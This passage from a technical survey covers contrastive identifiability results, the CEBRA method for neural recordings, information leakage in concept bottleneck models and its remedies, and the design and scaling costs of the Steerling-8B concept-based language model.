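A positive pair can also combine two kinds of data, such as an image and its caption. In *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues (2023) divide the latents of such data into *content* (identical in both), *style* (can change between them), and factors that affect only one. They prove that contrastive training of two encoders can separate the content from the other latents.

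The guarantee is *block-wise*. If the content consists of an object's horizontal and vertical position, the two learned latents together determine both coordinates and contain no other information, but each latent may be a complicated mixture of both. This is weaker than recovering each coordinate separately, but the theorem allows the content factors to depend on one another and the content to influence the style.

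The proof uses two properties of the loss with many negatives. The loss rewards the encoders for giving the same output for both members of a pair, so the output cannot depend on anything that changes between them. It also rewards outputs that are as spread out as possible, so the encoders cannot discard any of the content. The proof requires the number of latents to equal the number of content factors, and all factors to be continuous.

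In simulations, the learned latents predicted content with an R² of 0.95 or more and predicted the factors specific to one modality no better than chance. They encoded no style when all factors were independent. When factors of the same kind were correlated, the latents predicted style with an R² of 0.56, even though content did not influence style. Daunhawer and colleagues explain that correlated content factors have fewer effective dimensions, which leaves room in the latents for style. When content did influence style, the R² for style reached 0.89, because content then partly predicts style.

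The researchers then generated scenes with captions that gave the object's shape, position and colour. Shape and position were content, while colour was style because captions could name the same colour differently. The encoders captured shape and position well and mostly ignored properties found only in the images, such as rotation. Encoders with more latents than necessary also stored colour. The encodings should not have retained the captions' wording, but a classifier could still identify it with 48–80% accuracy. Daunhawer and colleagues think this happened because wording is a discrete factor, which the theorem does not allow.

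### CEBRA on neural recordings

The best-known scientific application is CEBRA, a method for finding latents in recordings of many neurons. Schneider, Lee and Mathis (2023), in *Learnable latent embeddings for joint behavioural and neural analysis*, describe it as a form of nonlinear ICA. An encoder turns a short window of neural activity into a few latents, and a version of InfoNCE trains it. The user decides what makes a positive pair:

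- CEBRA-Behaviour pairs moments with similar behaviour, such as the same position on a track.
- CEBRA-Time pairs moments that are close in time and needs no labels.
- A hybrid version uses both.

The first test used 100 simulated neurons driven by two latents. Over 100 runs, after a linear fit, CEBRA-Behaviour's latents matched the true ones better than those of four other methods did. The simulated latents were independent given the behaviour label, so the test did not cover cases where that assumption fails.

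They then used hippocampal recordings from four rats running back and forth on a 1.6-metre track, with 48 to 120 neurons per rat. They measured consistency as the R² of a linear map fitted from one rat's latents to another's. CEBRA-Behaviour was significantly more consistent across rats than the alternatives, and training on all the animals together increased the consistency further. Some of this agreement comes from the method, because the same kind of position label shaped every rat's latents and the researchers chose the settings by optimising consistency across rats.

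Shuffling the labels provides a null model. With the true labels for position and direction, a simple decoder predicted a rat's position from the latents with an R² of 73% and a median error of 5.8 cm. With shuffled labels, R² was −50%, which is worse than always guessing the average position, and the median error was 44.7 cm.

With true labels, the latents formed a ring, as we would expect if hippocampal activity depends on both position and direction, so that a round trip traces a loop. With shuffled labels, they covered a sphere, because the training objective places latents on a sphere and spreads unrelated points apart. CEBRA-Time also recovered the ring without any position labels. These results are good evidence that the ring came from the recordings rather than from the constraint. They do not show that the brain computes with these latents, and Schneider and colleagues acknowledge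 a gap in understanding how such latents relate to what neurons compute.

CEBRA also worked on other recordings. When a monkey moved a handle, 16 latents recovered the path of its hand with an R² of 88%, compared with 74% for a linear regression on all the neurons. When mice watched a film, CEBRA identified the part being shown with over 95% accuracy, where a guess counted as correct if it fell within a one-second window.

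### Successors and later comparisons

Several newer methods extend the guarantees or change how the pairs are made. *Self-supervised contrastive learning performs non-linear system identification* (González Laiz, Schmidt and Schneider, 2024) also recovers the rules by which latents change over time, including rules that switch between several linear forms. *Time-series attribution maps with regularized contrastive learning* (Schneider, González Laiz and colleagues, 2025) introduces xCEBRA, which estimates which latents influence which observed signals. It adds a regularisation term to the contrastive loss and has its own identifiability results. On synthetic data, it reliably distinguished real connections from absent ones. *TRACE* (Schmors, Gonschorek and colleagues, 2025) uses the repeated trials in many neuroscience experiments, which earlier contrastive methods had ignored.

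Comparisons by other groups show some of CEBRA's practical limits. *BRAID* (2025), which presents a competing method, notes that CEBRA uses only a limited window of time and does not learn explicit dynamics. *BrainWideBench* (2026), a benchmark of recordings from many brain regions, found that CEBRA's behaviour-based version often did worse on tasks that require a prediction for a whole sequence. The hybrid version tended to do better at predicting behaviour moment by moment. This fits the theory, in which the choice of u determines what the latents can recover.

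*BrainWideBench* also left out the version of CEBRA that trains on several sessions together, because it needs every target session during training and has no standard way to transfer to new ones. Schneider and colleagues had adapted a trained model to a new rat in a few steps, but this still required further training on the new rat's data.

### Large language models

None of the experiments in this section tested whether contrastive training recovers the true latents in a large language model. The caption experiment came closest, using a small convolutional network to encode short texts generated from templates. The comparisons of GPT-2 models in the previous section measured whether the models agree with one another, but models could agree without matching the factors behind the text.

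A direct test would need text generated from known factors, and pairs or auxiliary variables that change those factors in sufficiently varied ways. Many properties of text, such as its language or grammatical number, are discrete, while the InfoNCE and multimodal theorems assume continuous latents. Some researchers have added contrastive terms to sparse autoencoders trained on language models, but the theorems' guarantees apply there only if their assumptions hold.

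## Concept bottlenecks and the information that leaks through them

Concept labels fix what each latent stands for more directly than pairs of observations do. A *concept bottleneck model* learns from such labels and makes its prediction from the labelled latents alone, so people can read and correct them. Its main weakness is *leakage*, the information a latent carries beyond its concept. For example, the colour latent that was 1.0 for red squares and 0.9 for red circles also revealed shape.

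### Concepts first, then the answer

Researchers had built such models for recognising faces and animals by 2009, but end-to-end neural networks soon overtook them in accuracy. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, showed how to convert an ordinary network into one. They resize a layer so that it has one latent per concept, and add a loss term that pulls each latent towards its label. One part of the network, g, then maps an input x to the concept values, and another part, f, maps those values to the answer:

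ŷ = f(g(x))

The *concept loss* L_C measures how far g(x) is from the concept labels, and the *task loss* L_Y measures how far ŷ is from the correct answer. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training with them:

- *Independent* training fits g to the concept labels and fits f to the true concept values. The two parts first work together at test time.
- *Sequential* training fits g to the concept labels and then fits f to g's outputs.
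- *Joint* training fits both parts at once by minimising L_Y + λL_C.

Only joint training lets errors on the task change the concept latents, and a smaller λ gives the task more influence.

They tested the models on two datasets. One contains 36,369 knee X-rays labeled with ten concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and the task is to grade arthritis from 0 to 3. The other, CUB, contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 112 yes-or-no concepts, such as whether the wing is red.

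| Training | X-ray grade (root mean square error) | Bird species (error rate) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard network, no concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays, where a sequential model needed only about a quarter of the data to match the standard network. It did reduce accuracy on the birds, but joint training recovered most of the lost accuracy because it can adjust the latents to suit the task. Much leakage also arises from this adjustment.

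The bottleneck also changed what the network contained, rather than just exposing variables that ordinary training had already made easy to read. Linear classifiers fitted to the standard network's layers got 9% of the bird concepts wrong, compared with about 3% for the bottleneck models, and they also did worse on the X-ray concepts.

The concepts made the models somewhat more robust. In one test, the researchers trained the models on photos in which each bird species had its own kind of background, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The joint bottleneck misclassified 48% of the birds, compared with 63% for the standard network.

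### Correcting a concept

A user who disagrees with a predicted concept can overwrite it and let f recompute the answer. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concepts with the labels in the datasets. On the X-rays, correcting two concepts cut the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independent model did best, because its f had learned from true concept values. However, correcting the concepts made a joint model with λ = 0.01 slightly worse.

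On the bird dataset, correcting concepts in the sequential and joint models took an extra step because f takes *logits* as input. These are unbounded scores that a sigmoid function turns into probabilities. A probability of exactly 1 corresponds to an infinite logit, so the researchers set the logit of a true concept to the 95th percentile of its training values, and that of a false concept to the 5th. Corrections helped, but less than in the independent model. When f took probabilities instead, corrections worked better, but the error without any corrections rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

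Koh and colleagues acknowledge that the bird results are optimistic. They cleaned the labels by majority vote, so if most crows in the data had black wings, they labeled every crow as black-winged. The simulated user also never made a mistake.

### How one number can reveal the species

Suppose a model has to distinguish three equally common bird species, and "red wing" is the only concept. Species A and B have red wings, and species C does not. Someone who knows only whether the wing is red can name the right species at most two-thirds of the time. But if the latent is 0.9 for species A, 0.7 for B and 0.1 for C, and f has learned cut-offs at 0.5 and 0.8, f can distinguish all three.

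| Species | Red wing? | Latent | Answer | Corrected latent | Answer after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.9 | A | 1 | A |
| B | Yes | 0.7 | B | 1 | A |
| C | No | 0.1 | C | 0 | C |

Every latent is on the correct side of 0.5, so the concept accuracy is 100%. The task accuracy is also 100%, because f predicts the species from the difference between 0.9 and 0.7. Setting both latents to their true value of 1 erases that difference, and the task accuracy falls to 67%.

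Joint training favours this arrangement unless λ is large. Lowering species B's latent from 0.9 to 0.7 raises the usual concept loss (the negative logarithm of the probability of the true label) by 0.25 for each bird of that species. If both latents stayed at 0.9, the best output of f would be equal odds for A and B, which gives a task loss of log 2, about 0.69, on every red-winged bird. At λ = 1, the total loss is therefore lower with the leak.

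*Mutual information*, written I(U; V), measures how much knowing U reduces uncertainty about V. Write C for a true concept, Ĉ for its latent and Y for the answer. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines two forms of leakage:

- Task leakage: I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)
- Inter-concept leakage: I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ)

In the example, identifying the species takes 1.58 bits. The "red wing" latent supplies all of them, but the true wing colour supplies only 0.92. If only species B has a hooked beak, the latent also shows whether the beak is hooked, while the true wing colour gives just 0.25 bits about it. A single latent can therefore leak both kinds of information, about the species and about another concept.

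*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti et al., 2025) turns these ideas into scores. The score for task leakage is the latent's information about the answer minus the true concept's, divided by the total uncertainty about the answer. In the example, this is (1.58 − 0.92)/1.58, or 0.42. A negative difference counts as zero, since it indicates a badly learned concept. The score for leakage between concepts compares the information shared by two latents to the information shared by the two true concepts.

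High accuracy can hide leakage. On a synthetic dataset, Parisini and colleagues trained two models with concept accuracies of 99.3% and 99.5% and task accuracies of 99.0% and 99.1%. When they replaced every latent with its true concept, one model performed as well as those concepts allowed, and the other fell 30 percentage points short. Across eight datasets, the correlation between their task-leakage score and this shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. For an older score, the *oracle impurity score*, the correlation ranged from −0.06 to 0.82. The older score was also clearly positive for models built so that they cannot leak.

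If a bottleneck model gets worse as users correct its concepts, it is leaking, but a leaking model can also improve with corrections. The information scores are more sensitive, but they cover only one latent or one pair at a time, so they can miss information that can only be read from several latents together.

### The first demonstrations

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained models to predict a grade from X-rays, each using a single concept. If the bottleneck worked, such a model could do little better than predicting the grade from the concept's true value. For the tenth concept, predicting from the true value gave an error of 0.80 and the independent model had an error of 0.79, but the joint model reached 0.44. A joint model with all ten concepts reached 0.42, so a single latent labelled as one clinical concept carried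 almost as much information about the grade as the full set.

Margeloiu and colleagues also used saliency maps, which estimate the pixels that influence an output. In these maps, latents for wing pattern depended on the whole bird, even under independent training. They concede that saliency methods may be unsuited to this question. The finding is still plausible, because all training birds of a species share the same concept labels, so a network can predict the wing pattern correctly by recognising the species.

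Leakage can occur without joint training, which seemed to be the cause because it shapes the latents to suit the task. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) found this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits and trained a network on just two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". Both concepts were false for every remaining image, so they could not help distinguish odd digits from even ones. A second network, trained afterwards on the first network's outputs, still identified odd and even digits with 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

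The information leaked through the probabilities. An image's probability of being a 4 depends on its distance from the boundary between 4s and other digits, and this distance varies by digit. The two outputs therefore preserved much of the main direction of variation in the images, which alone predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy. Independent training would have prevented this leak, because f would have received only zeros as inputs during training and could not have learned to use the distances.

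Mahinpei and colleagues then tested two other ways of keeping the concepts pure. The first gave the network a spare latent for information that the labels omit. The task was to decide whether at least two of three independent numbers were positive, with labels for only two of them. Without a spare latent, a joint model scored 0.999 (1 is perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance), above the 0.875 possible from the two true labels alone. Adding a spare latent did not stop the leakage. The new latent did not reliably represent the third number, and it sometimes contained information about the first two.

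The second was *concept whitening*, which makes the latents uncorrelated. Each concept was still predictable from the other concepts' latents, because uncorrelated variables can depend on each other. For example, if x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, x and x² have zero correlation, but x determines x².

### Containing a concept and containing nothing else

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace these failures to the objective. The concept loss rewards a latent for containing its concept, but no term penalises it for containing anything else. A latent could encode the entire input and still satisfy the concept loss.

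Researchers measured how much the latents reduced uncertainty about properties outside the concept set, beyond what the true concepts revealed. In one test, the models had to recognise an object's shape, and the concept set did not include its horizontal position. The latents of a standard network removed 35% of the uncertainty about that position, and those of a bottleneck model removed 28%. The bottleneck's latents also removed 7% of the uncertainty about vertical position, which was irrelevant to the task. A network can therefore retain information irrelevant to its task simply because nothing in training removes it.

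*Concept embedding models* replace each single number with a vector, which gives leakage more room. For every concept and every input, the network computes a vector c⁺ for "present", a vector c⁻ for "absent", and a probability p. The task predictor f receives

p·c⁺ + (1 − p)·c⁻

Correcting a concept to "present" sets p to 1, so f receives c⁺. But the network computes c⁺ from the image, so in the three-bird example c⁺ could differ between species A and species B. The correction would not remove that difference, and f could still use it to predict the species. Good performance under correction is therefore no evidence against leakage in these models. Training usually includes random corrections, so f learns to respond to them.

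Parisini and colleagues found that task accuracy in these models follows the amount of task information in the vectors and has no clear relation to concept accuracy. They also cite an earlier experiment on CUB in which removing up to 90% of the concepts left accuracy essentially unchanged. A larger λ reduces leakage between concepts in ordinary bottleneck models, but in concept embedding models, better concept learning came with more of this leakage.

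### What it costs to stop the leak

The simplest way to reduce leakage is to increase λ. Parisini and colleagues found that this worked in ordinary bottleneck models, but only down to a minimum above zero. When λ was about 10 or more, the models often learned the task poorly or leaked more. Leakage was also higher in 14 of 15 comparisons when they removed concepts that the task needed, and in 7 of 9 when f was linear but the true relationship was not. In both situations f cannot compute the right answer from the labelled concepts alone, so training stores the missing information in the latents.

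**Binary concepts.** Rounding each latent to 0 or 1 removes the difference between 0.9 and 0.7. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes tests with concepts designed to be uninformative. Unrounded latents still gave high task accuracy, and rounding lowered it to about 0.5, the expected result for uninformative concepts. Rounding limits the information in each latent, but many latents together can still hold a lot, since ten binary values have 1,024 combinations. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless binary concepts captured more about the digit images than one might expect.

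Almudévar and colleagues add a term that penalises I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ), the information that latent Zⱼ holds about the input once the concept is known. For a yes-or-no concept, the term penalises the squared distance between the latent and a fixed target, which is +3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The encoder also adds random noise, which blurs small remaining differences. In the three-bird example, the penalty would pull species A and species B towards the same number. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) instead penalises all the information that the concept layer holds about the input, while the usual losses preserve the information needed for the concepts and the task.

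*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) lets the designer specify a graph of which concepts may influence other concepts and the answers. The network has no connections outside this graph. For pictures of clothing, the class "T-shirt" might depend only on the concept "tops", so its prediction cannot use information hidden in "shoes".

The table gives task accuracy with and without each remedy. The studies used different networks and concept sets, so accuracies are comparable only within a row.

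| Remedy | Study | Dataset | Ordinary joint bottleneck | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary concepts | Galliamov and colleagues | CUB birds | 70.8% | 65.0% |
| Penalty per latent, strongest setting | Almudévar and colleagues | CUB birds | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| Penalty per latent, strongest setting | Almudévar and colleagues | Object shapes | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Penalty on the whole layer | Galliamov and colleagues | CUB birds | 70.8% | 72.7% |
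| Fixed structure | Kalampalikis and colleagues | CUB birds | 73.8% | 71.1% |
| Fixed structure | Kalampalikis and colleagues | Clothing, incomplete concepts | 91.2% | 57.1% |

A working bottleneck should produce the two large drops. In the clothing test, even the true concepts allow only 60% accuracy, so most of the ordinary model's performance above that level came from leakage. The object-shape concepts are similarly uninformative about shape. On the birds, three of the four remedies lowered accuracy by about 3 to 6 percentage points.

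Some binary models recover accuracy by learning how concepts depend on one another, but they take much longer to train. On CUB, Kalampalikis and colleagues found that one such model took 14 times as long to train as an ordinary bottleneck and another took 9 times as long, while the model with the fixed structure took 2.4 times as long.

Galliamov and colleagues report that their penalty both improves accuracy and reduces leakage, which would suggest that the trade-off is avoidable. The accuracy gains are clear on CUB and larger on a third dataset, where accuracy rose from 79.7% to as much as 86.0%. The evidence about leakage is weaker. They measured it partly with the oracle impurity score, which does not measure task leakage and which Parisini and colleagues found unreliable. Galliamov and colleagues also found that their regularised models sometimes retained more information about the input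 than the ordinary ones, contrary to the aim of the penalty. Their models did improve more steadily as simulated users corrected concepts, so the penalty probably helps, but it may not do so by reducing leakage.

The penalty of Almudévar and colleagues has a clearer effect on what the latents contain. At its strongest setting, it removed all measurable information about position in the shape test, with almost no loss of concept accuracy on other datasets. It did much less on the small natural photographs in CIFAR-10, where the latents' information about omitted properties fell only from 18.5% to 17.6%. Measurements of chosen properties can also miss leakage. On another set of rendered shapes, the weakest penalty removed nearly all the information about wall and floor colour. But the model still recognised every shape, compared with only about 30% for stricter bottlenecks, so information about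 the shape itself was evidently still leaking.

In the clothing test, Kalampalikis and colleagues removed parts of the graph to see which ones mattered. Restricting only the links between concepts left accuracy at 90%, or 68% if the model also treated some concepts as mutually exclusive. Restricting the links from concepts to answers lowered it to 57% in every version, below the 60% ceiling. Leakage is still possible with these restrictions. If T-shirts and pullovers both depend on "tops", f can score T-shirts as 10c − 8 and pullovers as 0, where c is the latent, so that a c of 0.9 means T-shirt and 0.7 means pullover. Their measure of leakage also counts only accuracy above what the true concepts allow, so it would be zero for any model on CUB, where the true concepts determine the species.

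### The case for allowing leakage

A bottleneck without leakage can be accurate only if the concepts determine the answer. Formally, I(Y; X | C) must be close to zero, so that the input adds almost no information about the answer beyond what the concepts provide. Parisini and colleagues give a medical example in which a model recommends cancer treatment from concepts describing a local biopsy, but treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which those concepts omit. They conclude that such a task is unsuited to a concept bottleneck unless someone can supply better concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that nearly all real tasks are incomplete in this way, and that people will not accept a large loss of accuracy in exchange for interpretability. The problem is especially severe in language models, since no practical list of concepts determines the next word.

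*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) treats leakage between concepts as always undesirable, but accepts that well-controlled task leakage can be useful when the concepts are incomplete.

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage *benign* if each concept's representation splits into a part that corrections change and a residual part R that they leave alone, and two conditions hold:

- *Sufficiency*: the residual contains all the information about the answer that the concepts lack, so I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C).
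- *Localisation*: the part that users correct contributes as much to predicting the answer as the true concept would.

The three-bird model would satisfy both conditions if the "red wing" latent could only be 0 or 1 and a separate latent distinguished species A from species B. Setting "red wing" to its true value would then not affect the latent that distinguishes the species.

To encourage this, he adds a loss, L_int, which is the task loss computed with every labelled latent set to its true value. The residual keeps the value computed from the image, so f has to learn to combine true concepts with the leaked information. He tested it on CUB with only 22 concepts. A *hybrid* model with 22 labelled latents and 500 unlabelled ones reached 73.3% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained bottleneck. Its concept predictions were about as good as the bottleneck's, and it responded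 well to corrections. Without L_int, large hybrid models hardly responded to corrections.

Espinosa Zarlenga also checked whether the two models used the concepts in the same way. For each species, he listed the five latents with the largest weights in f. On average, the hybrid and the independent model shared 4.3 of the five, almost as many as two independent models trained from different random seeds (4.5). Without L_int, the overlap was only 2.0. He concludes that by the field's usual measures, the leaky model is no less interpretable.

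This shows that leakage need not prevent useful corrections. It is weaker evidence that the model is interpretable, because a list of the five largest weights does not measure the combined effect of 500 smaller ones. The hybrid model was about 26 percentage points more accurate on the birds than the independent model, and much of that gain must depend on unlabelled information. He replies that a model without leakage cannot fully explain its answers on an incomplete task either, and that a partial explanation is still useful. That is a reasonable defence of the model as a tool, but a person who reads only the concepts will not know why the model chose one species over another with the same labels.

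Kalampalikis and colleagues keep the unlabelled information in a separate channel and randomly switch off the whole channel during training to discourage the model from relying on it. This raised accuracy in the clothing test from 57.1% to 92.4%. The channel's outputs also show, at least, where the labelled concepts are insufficient. They varied for T-shirts and ankle boots, which the concepts cannot fully identify, and stayed nearly constant for trousers and dresses, which the concepts can.

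### Correcting only some of the concepts

L_int trains a model for the case in which a user corrects every concept, but users will rarely check dozens of them. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (October 2026), Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, studied what happens when a user corrects only some concepts. They call a set of corrections harmful if it makes the average task loss higher than it would be with no corrections.

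They prove that harm can be arbitrarily large even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as we like. A simpler example than theirs shows how corrections can make answers worse. Suppose the answer is whether the wing is red, and half the birds have red wings. The network gets the colour wrong on 10% of the images in each half, and a residual latent equals 1 on exactly those images. If f reverses the colour whenever the residual is 1, every answer is right. After a user corrects the colours, f reverses the correct value on those same images and gets 10% of the answers wrong. Sufficiency and localisation both hold exactly here, but they constrain only what the latents contain, not how f responds when a user changes one.

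L_int would penalise this failure because it occurs when all the concepts are correct, but L_int does not directly constrain states where only some concepts have been corrected. Verghese and colleagues therefore add a second loss, L_mono, which penalises any increase in task loss when one more concept is corrected. They sample these corrections at random during training. They also stop L_mono from changing the concept predictions, so only the residual and f adapt.

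They tested both losses on CUB with 80 different sets of 50 concepts. For each model, they corrected the concepts in 512 random orders and recorded the average loss after each correction.

| Measure | No extra loss | L_int | L_int and L_mono |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy without corrections | 77.9% | 78.2% | 78.1% |
| Average change in loss after all corrections | +0.0198 | −0.0019 | not quoted here |
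| Orders that pass through a harmful state | not quoted here | 91.2% | 51.4% |
| Average worst harm along the way | not quoted here | 0.0054 | 0.0004 |

With L_int alone, correcting all 50 concepts slightly lowered the average loss, whereas the same corrections raised it in the baseline model, which was trained with neither L_int nor L_mono. But most orders of correction still made the L_int model temporarily worse. These harms were frequent but small, about a quarter of the damage that full correction did to the baseline. Adding L_mono made harmful intermediate states less common and cut the average worst harm by 92.6%. Harm was greater when the concept set left more of the task unexplained.

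Some of the harmful states may be unrealistic. If a model wrongly predicts a black wing and a user first sets "red wing" to 1, the concepts briefly describe a wing that is both red and black, a combination that may never have appeared in f's training data. Koh and colleagues avoided this by correcting all the wing colours together. Verghese and colleagues corrected concepts in random order, so their figures may not match the harm from correcting related concepts together.

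## A concept bottleneck inside an 8-billion-parameter language model

No practical list of concepts is enough to determine the next word, so a concept bottleneck inside a language model has to let other information through. The largest model of this kind described here is Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that the company Guide Labs released in February 2026. Its last hidden layer is expressed as a sum of 33,732 named concepts, about 100,000 unnamed ones and a remainder. The sum is exact for every prediction, but it would be exact whatever the concepts meant.

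Guide Labs published the design and results in June 2026 in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. An August version, by Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), adds a section on post-training. Earlier bottlenecks for generating data were much smaller. In 2024, Ismail and colleagues added an unlabelled channel beside the labelled concepts, with a loss that pushed the two towards being orthogonal. Researchers later applied the idea to protein language models and single-cell data. For text, Sun and colleagues (2025) built a bottleneck from task-specific concepts, such as "world" and "sport" for sorting news. Backpack language models (2023) instead give each token several unnamed sense vectors.

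### Labelling a trillion tokens

Nobody could label the concepts in a trillion tokens by hand, so Guide Labs built an automatic system called Atlas. It works in three stages:

1. Mistral-Small-3.1, an open language model, wrote 10 to 15 free-form tags for each of 44 million short passages, or *chunks*. Most chunks have roughly 150 tokens, or 256 for mathematics and code.
2. A clustering algorithm sorted the 14 million distinct tags into 80,000 groups, so that "missing pet" and "missing dog" fell together. The team discarded about 17,000 incoherent groups, had Mistral name the others, and merged near-duplicates.
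3. The team trained a smaller model to predict the resulting concepts from text, and ran it on about 11 billion chunks.

Nearly all of the 33,732 concepts are topics, and 38% belong to science. About 126 cover tone, references to demographic groups, or matters relevant to alignment.

The labels are noisy. Mistral rated the smaller model's predictions, on chunks that model wasn't trained on, at 2.94 on average, where 2 means "weakly present" and 3 means "moderately present". The team counted a 2 as a success. Mistral had also generated the original tags and concept names, so it was partly rating its own output, although human raters scored small samples from the first two stages about 0.4 higher.

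The team also checked whether people could recognise the concepts. For each of 100 concepts, they listed the words with the highest *lift*, which is a word's frequency in the concept's chunks divided by its overall frequency. A word that makes up 1% of those chunks and 0.01% of all text has a lift of 100. Nine people saw only these words, proposed a name, and rated how well the words formed a concept. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of cases and an incoherent one in 17%.

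Eight people then rated competing names for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where each name came from. The Atlas names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names that other people had written. The names of two similar but different concepts averaged 2.72 and 2.08. This is good evidence that Mistral can name a group of texts, but the ratings cover about one concept in a thousand and do not test the language model's latents.

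### Splitting the hidden state

Steerling-8B is a *diffusion* language model, which learns to fill in masked tokens and can fill in several at once. At each position, its 32 layers produce a hidden state h, a vector of 4,096 numbers. In an ordinary language model, the logit of a token y is the inner product of h and that token's vector W_y. Steerling-8B first splits h into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε

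The first part, k̂ = Σ kᵢKᵢ, comes from the named concepts, which Guide Labs calls *known*. Each kᵢ is a number between 0 and 1 that estimates whether concept i is present, and Kᵢ is a vector the model learns for that concept. The second part, û, has the same form but comes from 101,196 *unknown* concepts without labels. The third part is the *residual*, ε = h − k̂ − û. The logit then splits in the same way:

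logit of y = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y

This design builds in the linear representation hypothesis, because each concept can affect the output only by adding a fixed direction scaled by the concept's strength. In the final model, at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts contribute at each position.

The residual is defined as h − k̂ − û, so the three parts always add up to h. Suppose h = (3, 1), one known concept has strength 0.5 and vector (2, 0), and û = (1.5, 0.5). Then k̂ = (1, 0) and the residual is (0.5, 0.5). If we replace the concept's vector with an arbitrary one, such as (0, −4), k̂ becomes (0, −2) and the residual becomes (1.5, 2.5), but the total is still (3, 1).

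As long as nobody edits a concept, the finished model would give the same outputs without the concept module, because its last steps subtract the concept information from the hidden state and then add it back. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) gives a step-by-step listing of the model that includes these steps.

The module does matter during training. The team applied *dropout* to the residual, randomly setting values to zero, so that the model could not rely on it fully. An earlier design in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) had no residual and fed only k̂ + û to the output layer. That design is a real bottleneck, at least for the known and unknown concepts together.

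### Four losses

The training objective adds three losses to the usual one for predicting tokens:

L = L_LM + λ₁L_concept + λ₂L_rec + λ₃L_indep

The concept loss ties each known latent to its label. Atlas labels whole chunks, but the model computes a probability for each token, so the team combines the token probabilities into the probability that the concept appears at least once. For a chunk of three tokens with probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, this is

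1 − (1 − 0.1)(1 − 0.2)(1 − 0.5) = 1 − 0.36 = 0.64

If the chunk has the label, the loss is −log 0.64, about 0.45. If it does not, the loss is −log 0.36, about 1.02.

The rule does not determine which token expresses the concept, since probabilities of 0.64, 0 and 0 would give the same loss. In a chunk of 150 tokens, a probability of 0.01 at every token combines to 0.78, so the model can detect a concept in the chunk without locating it at any particular token. The loss also treats every unlabelled concept as absent, so if Atlas misses a concept that is present, training penalises the model for detecting it.

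The *reconstruction loss*, L_rec, trains the unknown concepts to supply the part of h that the known concepts leave out, so the target for û is h minus the known part computed from the true labels. If h = (3, 1) and the known concepts contribute (2, 0), the target is (1, 1). If they contributed only (0.2, 0), the target would be (2.8, 1), and the unknown concepts could match it just as well. This loss shrinks the residual without requiring the known concepts to contribute much to h.

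The *independence loss*, L_indep, penalises covariance between k̂ and û to reduce duplication of the known concepts in the unknown ones. Zero covariance still allows nonlinear dependence, as with x and x² in concept whitening. The penalty also depends on scale, since halving û cuts the penalty to a quarter but leaves the correlation between k̂ and û unchanged.

All these losses treat û as a single vector, so none of them determines how it divides into individual unknown concepts. Guide Labs names these concepts after training by looking at the tokens each one promotes most (*Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B*, 2026). Some have clear themes, such as British spelling or words for "you" in six languages. On a coherence score computed from the model's representations, unknown concepts mostly scored between 0.20 and 0.30, compared with 0.35 to 0.45 for known ones. Guide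 Labs argues that post-hoc methods are ambiguous because activations can be split up in infinitely many ways, but its own unknown concepts have much the same problem.

To further reduce leakage, the team gave the output layer the true concept labels instead of the model's predictions early in pretraining, and half of the time later on. This is a partial version of the independent training that Koh and colleagues used. In a final stage of 150 billion tokens, called *mid-training*, the team phased out the true labels so that the model would learn to work without them. Without those labels, training again pushes the model to encode extra information in the concept latents.

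### What the bottleneck costs

To measure how much the concept module worsens performance, the team trained smaller diffusion and *autoregressive* models with and without it. Autoregressive models predict one token at a time. At each of several compute budgets, the team varied the model size and estimated the lowest achievable loss. They then fitted a power law, in which loss is proportional to compute raised to an exponent.

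| Model type | Exponent without concepts | Exponent with concepts | Fall in loss per tenfold compute, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | −0.060 | −0.070 | 12.9% and 14.9% |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | −0.072 | 11.5% and 15.3% |

Madsen and colleagues conclude that interpretability adds a small, fixed offset across three orders of magnitude of compute. The results don't show a growing penalty, but they don't establish a fixed one either. The offset they report is in the exponents, and the June version has no table of the difference in loss at equal compute. Because the exponents differ, the gap in loss changes with scale. Here it shrinks, probably because the same 33,732 concepts burden a small model more. The concept module holds about 89% of the parameters in the smallest model, compared with 4% in Steerling-8B.

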